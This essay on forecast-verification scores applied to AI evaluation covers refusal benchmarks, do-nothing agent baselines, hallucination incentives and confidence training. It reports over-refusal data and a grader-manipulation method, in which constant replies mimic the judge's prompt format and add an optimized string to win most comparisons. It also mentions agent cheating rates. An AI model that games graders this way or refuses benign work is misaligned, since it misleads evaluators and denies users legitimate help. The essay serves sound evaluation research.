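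On a balanced test set, F1 can rank an unskilled detector above a skilled one. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667. A detector that catches 45% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones gets 0.60, although its H − F is 0.40 and the first detector's is 0.

The problem is much smaller on Finley's table. Always warning would have given a critical success index of 0.018. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings would have needed only three hits to beat that, compared with the 1.8 expected by chance. For these two scores, then, unequal baselines do the most harm when events are common, as they often are in AI test sets but seldom are in severe weather.

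### The "equitable threat score" is not equitable

Gilbert's ratio with the chance hits removed, which is 0.216 for Finley, is one of the most widely used scores in meteorology. Mesinger and Black called it the equitable threat score in 1992 because it gives 0 to forecasters who always warn and to those who never do. Hogan and colleagues showed that it meets neither of Gandin and Murphy's requirements. It is not a weighted sum, because hits, misses and false alarms all appear in the denominator, and it gives random forecasters more than 0 on average.

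An example with four forecasts shows this. Suppose an event occurs on two of four occasions, and a forecaster issues warnings for two occasions picked at random. Both warnings are right one time in six, which scores 1, and both are wrong one time in six, which scores −1/3. Otherwise one is right and the score is 0, so the average score is 1/9. Peirce's score would be 1, −1 and 0 in these cases, which averages to 0.

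This hardly matters in practice. The excess falls below 0.01 with more than about 30 forecasts, and it is 0.0001 on Finley's table. Hogan and colleagues call such scores "asymptotically equitable" and prefer the name Gilbert skill score.

Some other scores have a much larger error. The odds ratio skill score is

(hits × correct negatives − misses × false alarms) / (hits × correct negatives + misses × false alarms).

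A forecaster who warns at random 2% of the time, over 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%, is unbiased, meaning that warnings are about as frequent as events. But the expected score is about −0.5, because 20 events with a 2% chance of a warning on each produce only 0.4 hits on average. About two times in three there are no hits, and the score is −1, the worst possible. A single hit raises it only to about 0.45.

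The symmetric extreme dependency score, designed for very rare events, also gives such a forecaster about −0.5. On both scores, the average comes within 0.01 of zero only when the sample exceeds 25,000 cases. As a rule of thumb, Hogan and colleagues recommend at least ten hits expected by chance. Finley's table has only 1.8 expected hits, and a random forecaster who issued as many warnings as he did would average about −0.15 on either score. Finley's skill is still not in doubt, because the probability of guessing as well as he did is about 6 × 10^−29 on either score. But a forecaster with slight skill and a small sample could easily average below zero.

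Hogan and colleagues keep the equal baseline and drop the weighted sum. This lets in the Heidke score, whose denominator depends on how often the forecaster warns but which still averages 0 for random warnings at any frequency. It also allows a repair. If E is the average score of random forecasters with the same number of warnings, then

(score − E) / (maximum score − E)

is equitable, provided that E and the maximum are finite. The repair raises Finley's odds ratio skill score from 0.957 to 0.963 and his symmetric extreme dependency score from 0.593 to 0.646.

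Rodwell and colleagues think the weighted sum is worth keeping. Its weights are fixed before anyone looks at the forecasts, so a weather centre can see why one system scored better than another on a particular day. This is convenient but unrelated to giving all guessers the same score, and Hogan and colleagues seem right to separate the two. Their change weakens the case for Peirce's score, though. It is the only score that is equitable in the 1992 sense, but if only an equal baseline is required, Heidke's score qualifies too.

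The claim that no score is equitable for rare events goes back to Caren Marzban, who in 1998 used the word for a different property. Marzban called a score equitable if forecasters get their best result by warning exactly as often as the event occurs. A score can give all guessers zero and still fail this test by encouraging too many warnings. Peirce's score fails badly for rare events, because forecasters do best on it by issuing many more warnings than there are events. Every score that Marzban examined failed. Hogan and colleagues do not dispute the finding but think the property needs another name.

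For probability forecasts, Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that a wide class of scores cannot both reward honest probabilities and give every unskilled forecaster the same score. When a score has no common baseline, they advise finding the best result any unskilled forecaster could get and counting only results above it as skill. AI evaluators can follow this advice for almost any test.

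### Models that refuse everything

Suppose a chatbot safety test contains only harmful requests and is scored by the share the model refuses. If a refusal counts as a warning, this share is a hit rate. A model that refuses every request, including requests for recipes, scores 100%. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as perfectly harmless but completely useless.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A model that answers everything would get full marks on these prompts alone, so XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones as little as possible. For example, the Python process becomes a person. The refusal rate on the safe prompts corresponds to F, and the rate on the unsafe prompts to H. A model that refuses every prompt or answers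 every prompt has H − F = 0.

The early results showed why both sets were necessary. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Meta withdrew Llama 2's system prompt after this and other criticism, and without it the model fully refused 14% of the safe prompts.

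Ordinary harmless prompts can't replace lookalikes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But on XSTest's safe prompts, which are lookalikes, the defences raised refusals by about 8 and 16 percentage points. A false-alarm rate depends on which non-events are in the sample, so a tornado forecaster will have fewer false alarms if most of the days without tornadoes are cloudless.

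Later tests use more closely matched pairs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the same event or institution in both prompts but changes the request from factual explanation to persuasion, so a model cannot separate the two by topic.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did something similar for biology. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set poses the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin. In May 2026 they gave each prompt five times to 19 models and scored the models by Youden's J, which is Peirce's H − F. The table shows six of the models. For the last column, 15 plainly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones.

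| Model | Refused, all prompts | Refused, benign (F) | Refused, dual-use (H) | H − F | H − F, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
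| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi refused most often, and on a test of dual-use requests alone it would have looked very safe. But it refused the benign requests nearly as often. With 47 prompts in each group, a difference of four points could easily be chance, so on this evidence Kimi is hard to distinguish from a model that refuses 19 requests out of 20 at random. Llama sits at the other end, answering almost everything, and H − F is close to zero for both. Claude became less discriminating between versions 4.5 and 4.7. It already refused every dual-use request, so the only thing that could change was the rate of wrongful refusals, which more than doubled. (These figures are for the models as customers reach them, including any filters the company has added.)

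Gemini moves from eighth place among the 19 models to second between the last two columns. The dual-use requests describe legitimate research on dangerous targets, and it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. If it should not, a score should neither penalize Gemini for its low refusal rate on them nor credit Claude for its 100%. H − F removes the advantage of refusing everything, but evaluators still have to decide which requests count as events.

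### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using software, can also give a constant answer by stopping immediately. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Doing nothing can pass because some customers ask for refunds they are not entitled to, and the scorer mainly checks the final state of the database, which is the same as after a correct refusal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a slightly lower figure for the shop, 5 out of 115 tasks.

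A score of 45% on the airline tasks therefore means much less than 45% on the shop tasks. Subtracting the baseline from each score and dividing by 100% minus the baseline, as in the repair by Hogan and colleagues, gives 11% for the airline tasks and 41% for the shop tasks.

An agent that does nothing can even outscore one that does the work. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test in which an agent moved code from one database system to another. One measure compared the new code's output with the original's. More than half of the first 20 pieces of code produced no output in the original, so an empty file matched them perfectly. The empty file beat the real agent on every headline measure published up to then. *Beyond Leaderboards* proposes that a measure should serve as a headline only if a working agent scores higher on it than one that does nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*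 (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it had to summarise and then stopped. It received a perfect score, although the test's own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from psychology experiments, publishes a full baseline of this kind. Its developers ran a script that presses random keys, ten times on each of ten tasks, and scored it with the same code used for the real agents. The script averaged 31.3 on the composite score. An earlier run had revealed four checks that random key presses passed too easily. The developers tightened two of these, replaced one and dropped the other.

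The same check is at least as important for safety benchmarks as for these capability benchmarks, because an agent that does nothing will usually avoid misbehaving. On Gray Swan's test of cheating, an agent that stopped immediately would cheat in 0% of runs, better than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the agent also completed a reasonable share of the tasks.

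RefusalBench, a recent safety test, comes close to publishing a constant-answer baseline. None of its 19 models is an artificial one that always refuses, but Weidener and colleagues hardly needed one, because any constant answer scores zero on H − F and Kimi is an example of a model that refuses almost everything. *Beyond the Prompt* uses the undefended model as its baseline for refusals, which shows how many wrongful refusals a defence adds but not how much of the defence's protection a model could match by refusing everything.

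### One reply to every question

Many tests use a language model as the grader, and a constant answer can score surprisingly well on them. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text whatever the question, and tested them on three popular benchmarks of general helpfulness, all graded by a version of GPT-4. In AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500), the grader compares each reply with one from a reference model. In MT-Bench (80), it gives marks from 1 to 10.

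They first tried replies that contained only self-praise, such as claims to be accurate, relevant and complete. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the grader's instructions, so that the grader treated part of the reply as the material it was supposed to judge. This won 76.8%, after the benchmark's usual correction for length. Adding a string of text that they had found by automated trial and error raised the figure to 86.5%.

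| Benchmark | Best constant reply | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

They tuned the reply on a separate public set of questions, so they did not need to see the test questions. Keeping the exact wording of the grader's instructions secret did not help either. In an experiment with a smaller grader, replies tuned on paraphrased instructions still won about 90% of comparisons when the grader used the real instructions.

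This failure differs from Finley's. "No tornado" scored well because it was nearly always true, whereas the null model scored well because its reply, which answered nothing, confused the grader. The result applies only to tests in which a model grades the answers, not to those that check answers against a known solution.

It does show how hard it can be to follow Jolliffe and Stephenson's advice. A yes-or-no forecaster has only two constant answers, and Gilbert could work out the better one by hand. With free text, there are practically unlimited constant answers, and the best may be one that nobody would think to try. An evaluator who had tested AlpacaEval only with the self-praising replies would have measured a baseline of under 1%, when the true baseline was at least 86.5%.

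## Scores that reward saying something other than one's belief

Some scores give forecasters a reason to state something other than what they believe. Murphy found no sign that the critics of 1884 to 1893, who discussed chance, rarity and economic value, had considered how a score might affect a forecaster's decision to warn. They also had no probability forecasts to score. The earliest that Murphy mentions date from 1906, although Nichols had pointed out in 1890 that phrases such as "is probable" and "is possible" amount to a crude scale of probability.

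In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau warned that forecasters might choose their forecasts to suit the scoring system, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier observed that working out how different forecasts would affect the score is often easier than working out the weather, and argued that a good scheme should therefore not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. Brier doubted that this was possible in general, but thought it could be done for probability forecasts.

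### Why Brier squared the error

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a tornado is 10%. An obvious way to score a stated probability p is to measure its distance from what happened, counting a tornado as 1 and no tornado as 0. Lower is better. The forecaster expects this linear score to be

0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p = 0.1 + 0.8p,

which is lowest when p is 0. Honesty costs 0.18 and a claim that tornadoes are impossible costs 0.10. The same thing happens with any belief below 50%, while for beliefs above 50% the best statement is 100%. Forecasters who wanted a good score would give up probabilities and go back to saying yes or no.

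Brier's score squares the distance. The expected score is then

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p² = 0.09 + (p − 0.1)²,

which is lowest when p is 10%. For any belief q it is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can do nothing about q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is, and adds to it only by stating something other than q.

The table gives the expected scores for the same 10% belief. It includes the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

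| Stated probability | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper. In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe takes the definition from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by forecasting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if they can get it in no other way. Murphy and Epstein also say that meteorologists should not hedge, but that those whose employers score them should be expected to hedge if it helps their scores. A proper score removes the apparent conflict between these maxims, because hedging does not improve the expected score.

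The term "hedging" is slightly misleading because it ordinarily means covering oneself with a vaguer statement or an opposite bet. In meteorology, hedging occurs whenever the forecast differs from the forecaster's judgement (Jolliffe, 2008, *The impenetrable hedge*). Someone who believes 10% but says 0% to improve their expected linear score has hedged by sounding more certain.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Both scores are twice what today's version would give, because the original adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".) In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more. Some colleagues disliked the method, and Brier thought this was partly because they were disillusioned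 to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

Propriety also matters when nobody has a reason to misreport their beliefs. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that even if the weather follows the probabilities in one forecast, an improper score can be expected to rank another forecast above it. A weather centre that used such a score to choose between two computer models might therefore pick the worse one.

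A proper score can stop rewarding honest forecasts if only the winner matters. *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy*, by Colin, a US National Weather Service forecaster, distinguishes between forecasting accurately and competing against a rival. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 10% chance, and one of them says so. If the other says 9%, the expected Brier score is very slightly worse, 0.0901 instead of 0.0900, but that forecast beats the honest one whenever the event doesn't happen, which both forecasters expect nine times out of ten.

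### Rare events and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is proper, but because it squares errors, it barely penalizes forecasters on average for calling a rare event impossible. On Finley's 2,803 occasions, someone who always said 0% would have scored 51 / 2,803 = 0.0182, and someone who always stated the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.0179. The difference is the square of the base rate, so for an event that happens once in 10,000 cases, it is one hundred-millionth.

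The logarithmic score separates these forecasters much more clearly.

| Forecast for Finley's 2,803 occasions | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0182 | infinite |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0182 | 0.127 |
| Always 1.8%, the base rate | 0.0179 | 0.091 |
| 28% where Finley warned, 0.9% elsewhere | 0.0153 | 0.068 |

A forecaster who always says 0.1% understates the danger by a factor of 18. Their Brier score is about 2% worse than if they had always stated the base rate, and their logarithmic score is about 39% worse.

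The bottom row converts Finley's yes-or-no forecasts into probabilities, using how often tornadoes followed each kind. This favors him, since he could not have known those frequencies in advance. His Brier score is then 14.2% better than that of always forecasting the base rate. This improvement equals the 0.142 that Doolittle calculated in 1884, because both are the squared correlation between forecasts and tornadoes. Treating his forecasts as 100% and 0% instead gives a Brier score of 0.034, which is one minus his accuracy, and he again does worse than the forecaster who never expects a tornado.

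The statistician I. J. Good suggested the logarithmic score for weather forecasts in 1952 and, according to Bröcker and Smith, even proposed that the UK Met Office's funding should depend on it. The score's main practical problem is that one tornado after a forecast of 0% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Bröcker and Smith advise using a different score to rank forecasters who insist on 0%. For dangerous events the severity seems mostly justified, because someone told that a tornado is impossible has no reason to prepare. But a few surprises can decide the whole ranking, so the logarithmic score requires a large sample.

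### A score cannot be both proper and equitable

Always saying 0% and always stating the base rate are equally unskilled, but they get different results on both scores, so neither score is equitable. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in a few lines that this is unavoidable.

Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it does not. The total score is the average of these penalties. A forecaster who believes q expects a penalty of

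(1 − q) × S₀(p) + q × S₁(p).

If the score is proper, this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero. Writing S₀′ and S₁′ for the slopes of the two penalties, this means that

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p).

Now take an unskilled forecaster who states the same p every time, and let b be the base rate. The average penalty in the long run is

(1 − b) × S₀(p) + b × S₁(p).

If the score is equitable, this must be the same for every p, so its slope is zero everywhere:

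S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −b / (1 − b).

No score can be both proper and equitable, because a proper score must have a ratio that changes with the forecast and an equitable score must have one that stays fixed. The linear score's ratio is always −1, so it is never proper, but it is equitable when the base rate is 50%.

The proof covers scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict extends to other scores, but had not proved it. They preferred propriety to equitability, which they considered largely irrelevant to probability forecasts. This seems right, because an evaluator cannot recover a belief that the forecaster never stated, but can account for unequal baselines afterwards by comparing each forecaster with the best unskilled one.

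The Brier skill score divides a forecaster's Brier score by the score for always forecasting the base rate, and subtracts the result from 1. Many users calculate the base rate from the same season they are scoring. The divisor then depends on the weather the forecaster was trying to predict, and the skill score is no longer strictly proper in a finite sample. For a rare event, the divisor is smallest in quiet seasons, so errors in those seasons count for more, and a forecaster can gain a little by stating every probability slightly too low. Taking the base rate from earlier records avoids this.

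### When the forecaster has to give one answer

Finley had to choose between "favourable" and "unfavourable" and could not give a probability such as 10%, so it is not obvious what hedging would mean for him. Jolliffe points out that if such forecasters are really certain each time, their beliefs are plainly wrong, but if their beliefs are probabilities, every yes or no differs from what they believe and they always hedge.

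Murphy and Daan proposed a solution in 1985. They assumed that a forecaster has probabilities in mind and a directive, which is a rule for turning them into a single answer. A score is consistent with a directive if following that directive gives the best expected score. Accuracy is consistent with "warn if a tornado is more likely than not". Peirce's score, H − F, is consistent with "warn if the chance is above the base rate". A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% should therefore say "no tornado" under the rule for accuracy and "tornado" under the rule for Peirce's score. Both answers are honest as long as everybody knows the rule. Jolliffe was uneasy about this definition and wondered whether forecasters should instead choose the directive to suit the score.

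Jolliffe also conjectured that an equitable score makes hedging impossible for yes-or-no forecasts, but forecasters can hedge on Peirce's score by choosing which forecasts to change. Over-forecasting raises the score if they add the extra warnings in the districts where the event is most likely. Peirce's score had seemed to support the conjecture because randomly changing some warnings to non-warnings, or the reverse, lowers it, though Jolliffe asked whether there were other ways to depart from one's beliefs.

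The same problem arises with forecasts of quantities. Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by forecasting the mean. If they believe there is a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none, their best forecast is 10 mm, even though they are certain that 10 mm will not fall.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1,000 |
| 10 mm | 900 |
| 100 mm | 9,000 |

The forecaster with the best score never predicts a flood. This matters for AI weather models trained to minimise squared error, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast. When a storm's path is uncertain, such a model minimises its expected error by producing a map that spreads a weakened storm over all the possible locations. This map may estimate the average well but still be useless for warnings.

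Asking for a full range of probabilities does not solve this by itself. Bröcker and Smith examine a score that averages the squared distance between the observation and each value in the forecast range, weighted by that value's probability. Lower scores are better. An honest forecaster expects a score of twice the variance of the weather. One who puts all the probability very close to the mean can expect half that, so the score is improper and again discourages forecasters from mentioning extremes.

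### Exams that reward guessing

Developers usually test language models with questions that have right and wrong answers, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading is one reason models state falsehoods confidently, because a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. On a test graded this way, guessing would have been sensible, since a random date is right about once in 365 times.

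"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, might still give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing a falsehood. These benchmarks test capability, but developers use them to decide which models and training methods to keep, so the incentive to guess can affect models that are never shown the marking scheme.

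Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to put the size of the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model that has a probability c of being right expects to earn

c − L × (1 − c)

by answering. This is above 0 only if c is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets t = L / (1 + L), which gives

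L = t / (1 − t).

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.) In Murphy and Daan's terms, the examiner has stated a directive and chosen a score consistent with it. The method shows whether the model's confidence is above the threshold, but not the exact confidence.

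*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes many fewer errors.

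They also tried a simple method for reducing errors on four larger models from 2025. Each model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
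| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check improves all four scores when the scoring includes a stated penalty.

Penalizing errors also changes the ranking of the models. The same article rescores the original answers, which were given without any mention of a penalty, by deducting a point for each error. Claude then scores 0.07, GPT-5 0.05 and Grok 0.02, which moves Claude from last place on accuracy to second. Subtracting these scores from the accuracies gives error rates of about 30% for Claude, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok. Claude had left about a third of the questions unanswered.

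Telling the models about the penalty raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so they adjusted to it, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and a model that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that its experiment was not a controlled comparison of the four models and, more importantly, that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test that states one measures whether a model can follow stated stakes, but a model that does this well could still guess freely when nobody mentions the stakes. A test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use, but somebody then has to decide how bad each error is, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a wrong expansion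 of an acronym.

### Training models to follow a threshold

Developers can use the same penalty in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored higher. Wu and colleagues put varying thresholds in the questions and used the penalty t / (1 − t), but their model behaved almost identically at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training method.

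The method collects a group of attempts at one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know". The rewards are −1 and 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −9 and 0 if it is 9. Both pairs become −1 and +1 after the subtraction and division, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It can matter only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

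He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down all rewards at high thresholds, which does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. On eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the threshold was 10% and on 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was well short of the 90% requested.

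### Training models to state their confidence

A more direct approach is to ask for a probability and score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence c, and rewarded it with

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for being right, minus a Brier score.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. That answer gets a perfect Brier score, but its total reward is 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward than a less likely one.

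The logarithmic score fails here, although it is better than Brier's at exposing someone who calls a rare event impossible. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0, unless it had an answer at least 65% likely to be right. Weather forecasters cannot exploit this because they do not control the weather, but a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. Doolittle's djinn similarly arranged tornadoes to fit the predictions.

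The Brier reward is also closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Multiplying the points at each threshold t by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence c answers at every threshold below c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns c − c²/2 if it is right and loses c²/2 if it is wrong, which is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Stating a confidence honestly is therefore equivalent to making the right decision about whether to answer at every threshold.

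Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers grouped by confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

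| | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tests, where a large gap of 21 percentage points remained. Damani and colleagues also got most of the benefit on HotpotQA by training a second model to judge the first one's answers. This left a calibration error of 0.07, but it requires running two models.

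In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be less impressed by a low calibration error. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It resembles the forecaster who states the base rate every day. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same Brier reward, calibration error fell but discrimination did not improve.

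Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model expressed confidence before this training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, whether right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that rarely gives a confidence of 40% has little chance to learn that 40% would have scored better. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They then tried training the model first on examples with confidences from low to high. This improved both calibration and discrimination with five different methods of subsequent training.

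These results are consistent with the gain in discrimination on HotpotQA. Missing paragraphs are a fairly visible reason for doubt, and a model may be less able to detect a mistake in its own algebra. The results mean that any report of calibration error should include a measure of discrimination.

Researchers also disagree about whether training for calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible model under their reward loses no accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the two goals still conflict during training, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewards more tolerant of overconfidence favoured accuracy, while stricter ones favoured calibration. These claims can both be true, because training may not produce the best possible model.

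### Stated confidence in safety tests

Safety evaluation has adopted little of this. The work on confidence training used trivia, science and mathematics. Gray Swan's tracker counts runs in which an agent cheats, and XSTest and RefusalBench count refusals. None of these three collects probabilities. Hallucination tests come closest. One recent "net score" subtracts a point for each wrong answer, but this checks confidence only against a fixed threshold of 50%.

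Before releasing a new model, OpenAI registers predictions of how often it will misbehave. Each prediction is a single rate, and OpenAI judges it by how many times too high or too low it is. A forecaster who wants the smallest typical error on this measure should state the median of the rates they consider possible. If they think the rate is probably 1 in 100,000 but has a 10% chance of being 100 times higher, the median is still 1 in 100,000. The expected number of incidents depends on the average, which is nearly 11 in 100,000. A range of rates with probabilities attached would convey both the median and the average.

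Detectors would be the easiest place to start, since many already produce a number before it is converted to a flag. An evaluator could ask a monitor for the probability that an agent's action is harmful and score the answer. The Brier score would be a poor choice on realistic traffic. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that always outputs 0% scores 0.0001, and one that always outputs the base rate gets the same score to three significant figures. The logarithmic score would distinguish them after the first harmful action, when the 0% forecast would receive an infinite penalty. The evaluator could limit the penalty for a missed harmful action by setting a minimum permitted probability, such as one in a million, which caps it at 13.8. That minimum has to be well below the base rate, or monitors could not report their actual estimates for ordinary actions.

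## False alarms, warning thresholds and base rates in use

Even if a monitor gives a well-calibrated probability of harm, someone must still decide how high that probability has to be to justify an alarm. Tornado forecasters had the same problem in the 1880s, and Peirce and Nichols approached it by asking what a warning was worth.

### What a warning is worth

Peirce's article of 1884 contained a formula for the profit from a set of forecasts as well as a skill score. Let G be the gain from a correct tornado warning and K the loss from a false one, such as the expense of preparing for nothing. The average profit per forecast is then

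(G × hits − K × false alarms) / total forecasts.

For Finley's forecasts, the average net gain is (28G − 72K) / 2,803, where G is the gain from a correct warning and K is the loss from a false one. This is positive if G is more than about 2.6 times K. The formula leaves out missed tornadoes because an unforecast tornado does the same damage as it would have done without any forecasts. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

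Nichols worked out gains and losses for rain forecasts in 1890, and insisted on comparing them with what people would have gained or lost by relying on experience and the look of the sky. An accurate forecast can still be worthless to somebody who would have made the same decisions without it. Nichols also held that graver events justify warnings at a lower probability. For unimportant events he thought the probability should be high, since mistakes would discredit the service for little benefit.

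The modern version of this argument is the cost-loss rule. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. Somebody who believes that the event has probability q expects to lose q × L by doing nothing, and pays C by acting. Acting is cheaper when

q > C / L.

Peirce's formula gives the same answer. The gain from a correct warning is L − C and the loss from a false one is C, so the expected profit is q × (L − C) − (1 − q) × C, which equals q × L − C.

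A hypothetical railway runs through all 18 of Finley's districts and loses $1,000 whenever it is unprepared for a tornado. The table shows its total expense for the season under three policies.

| Cost of the precaution | Always take it | Never take it | Take it when Finley warned |
|---|---|---|---|
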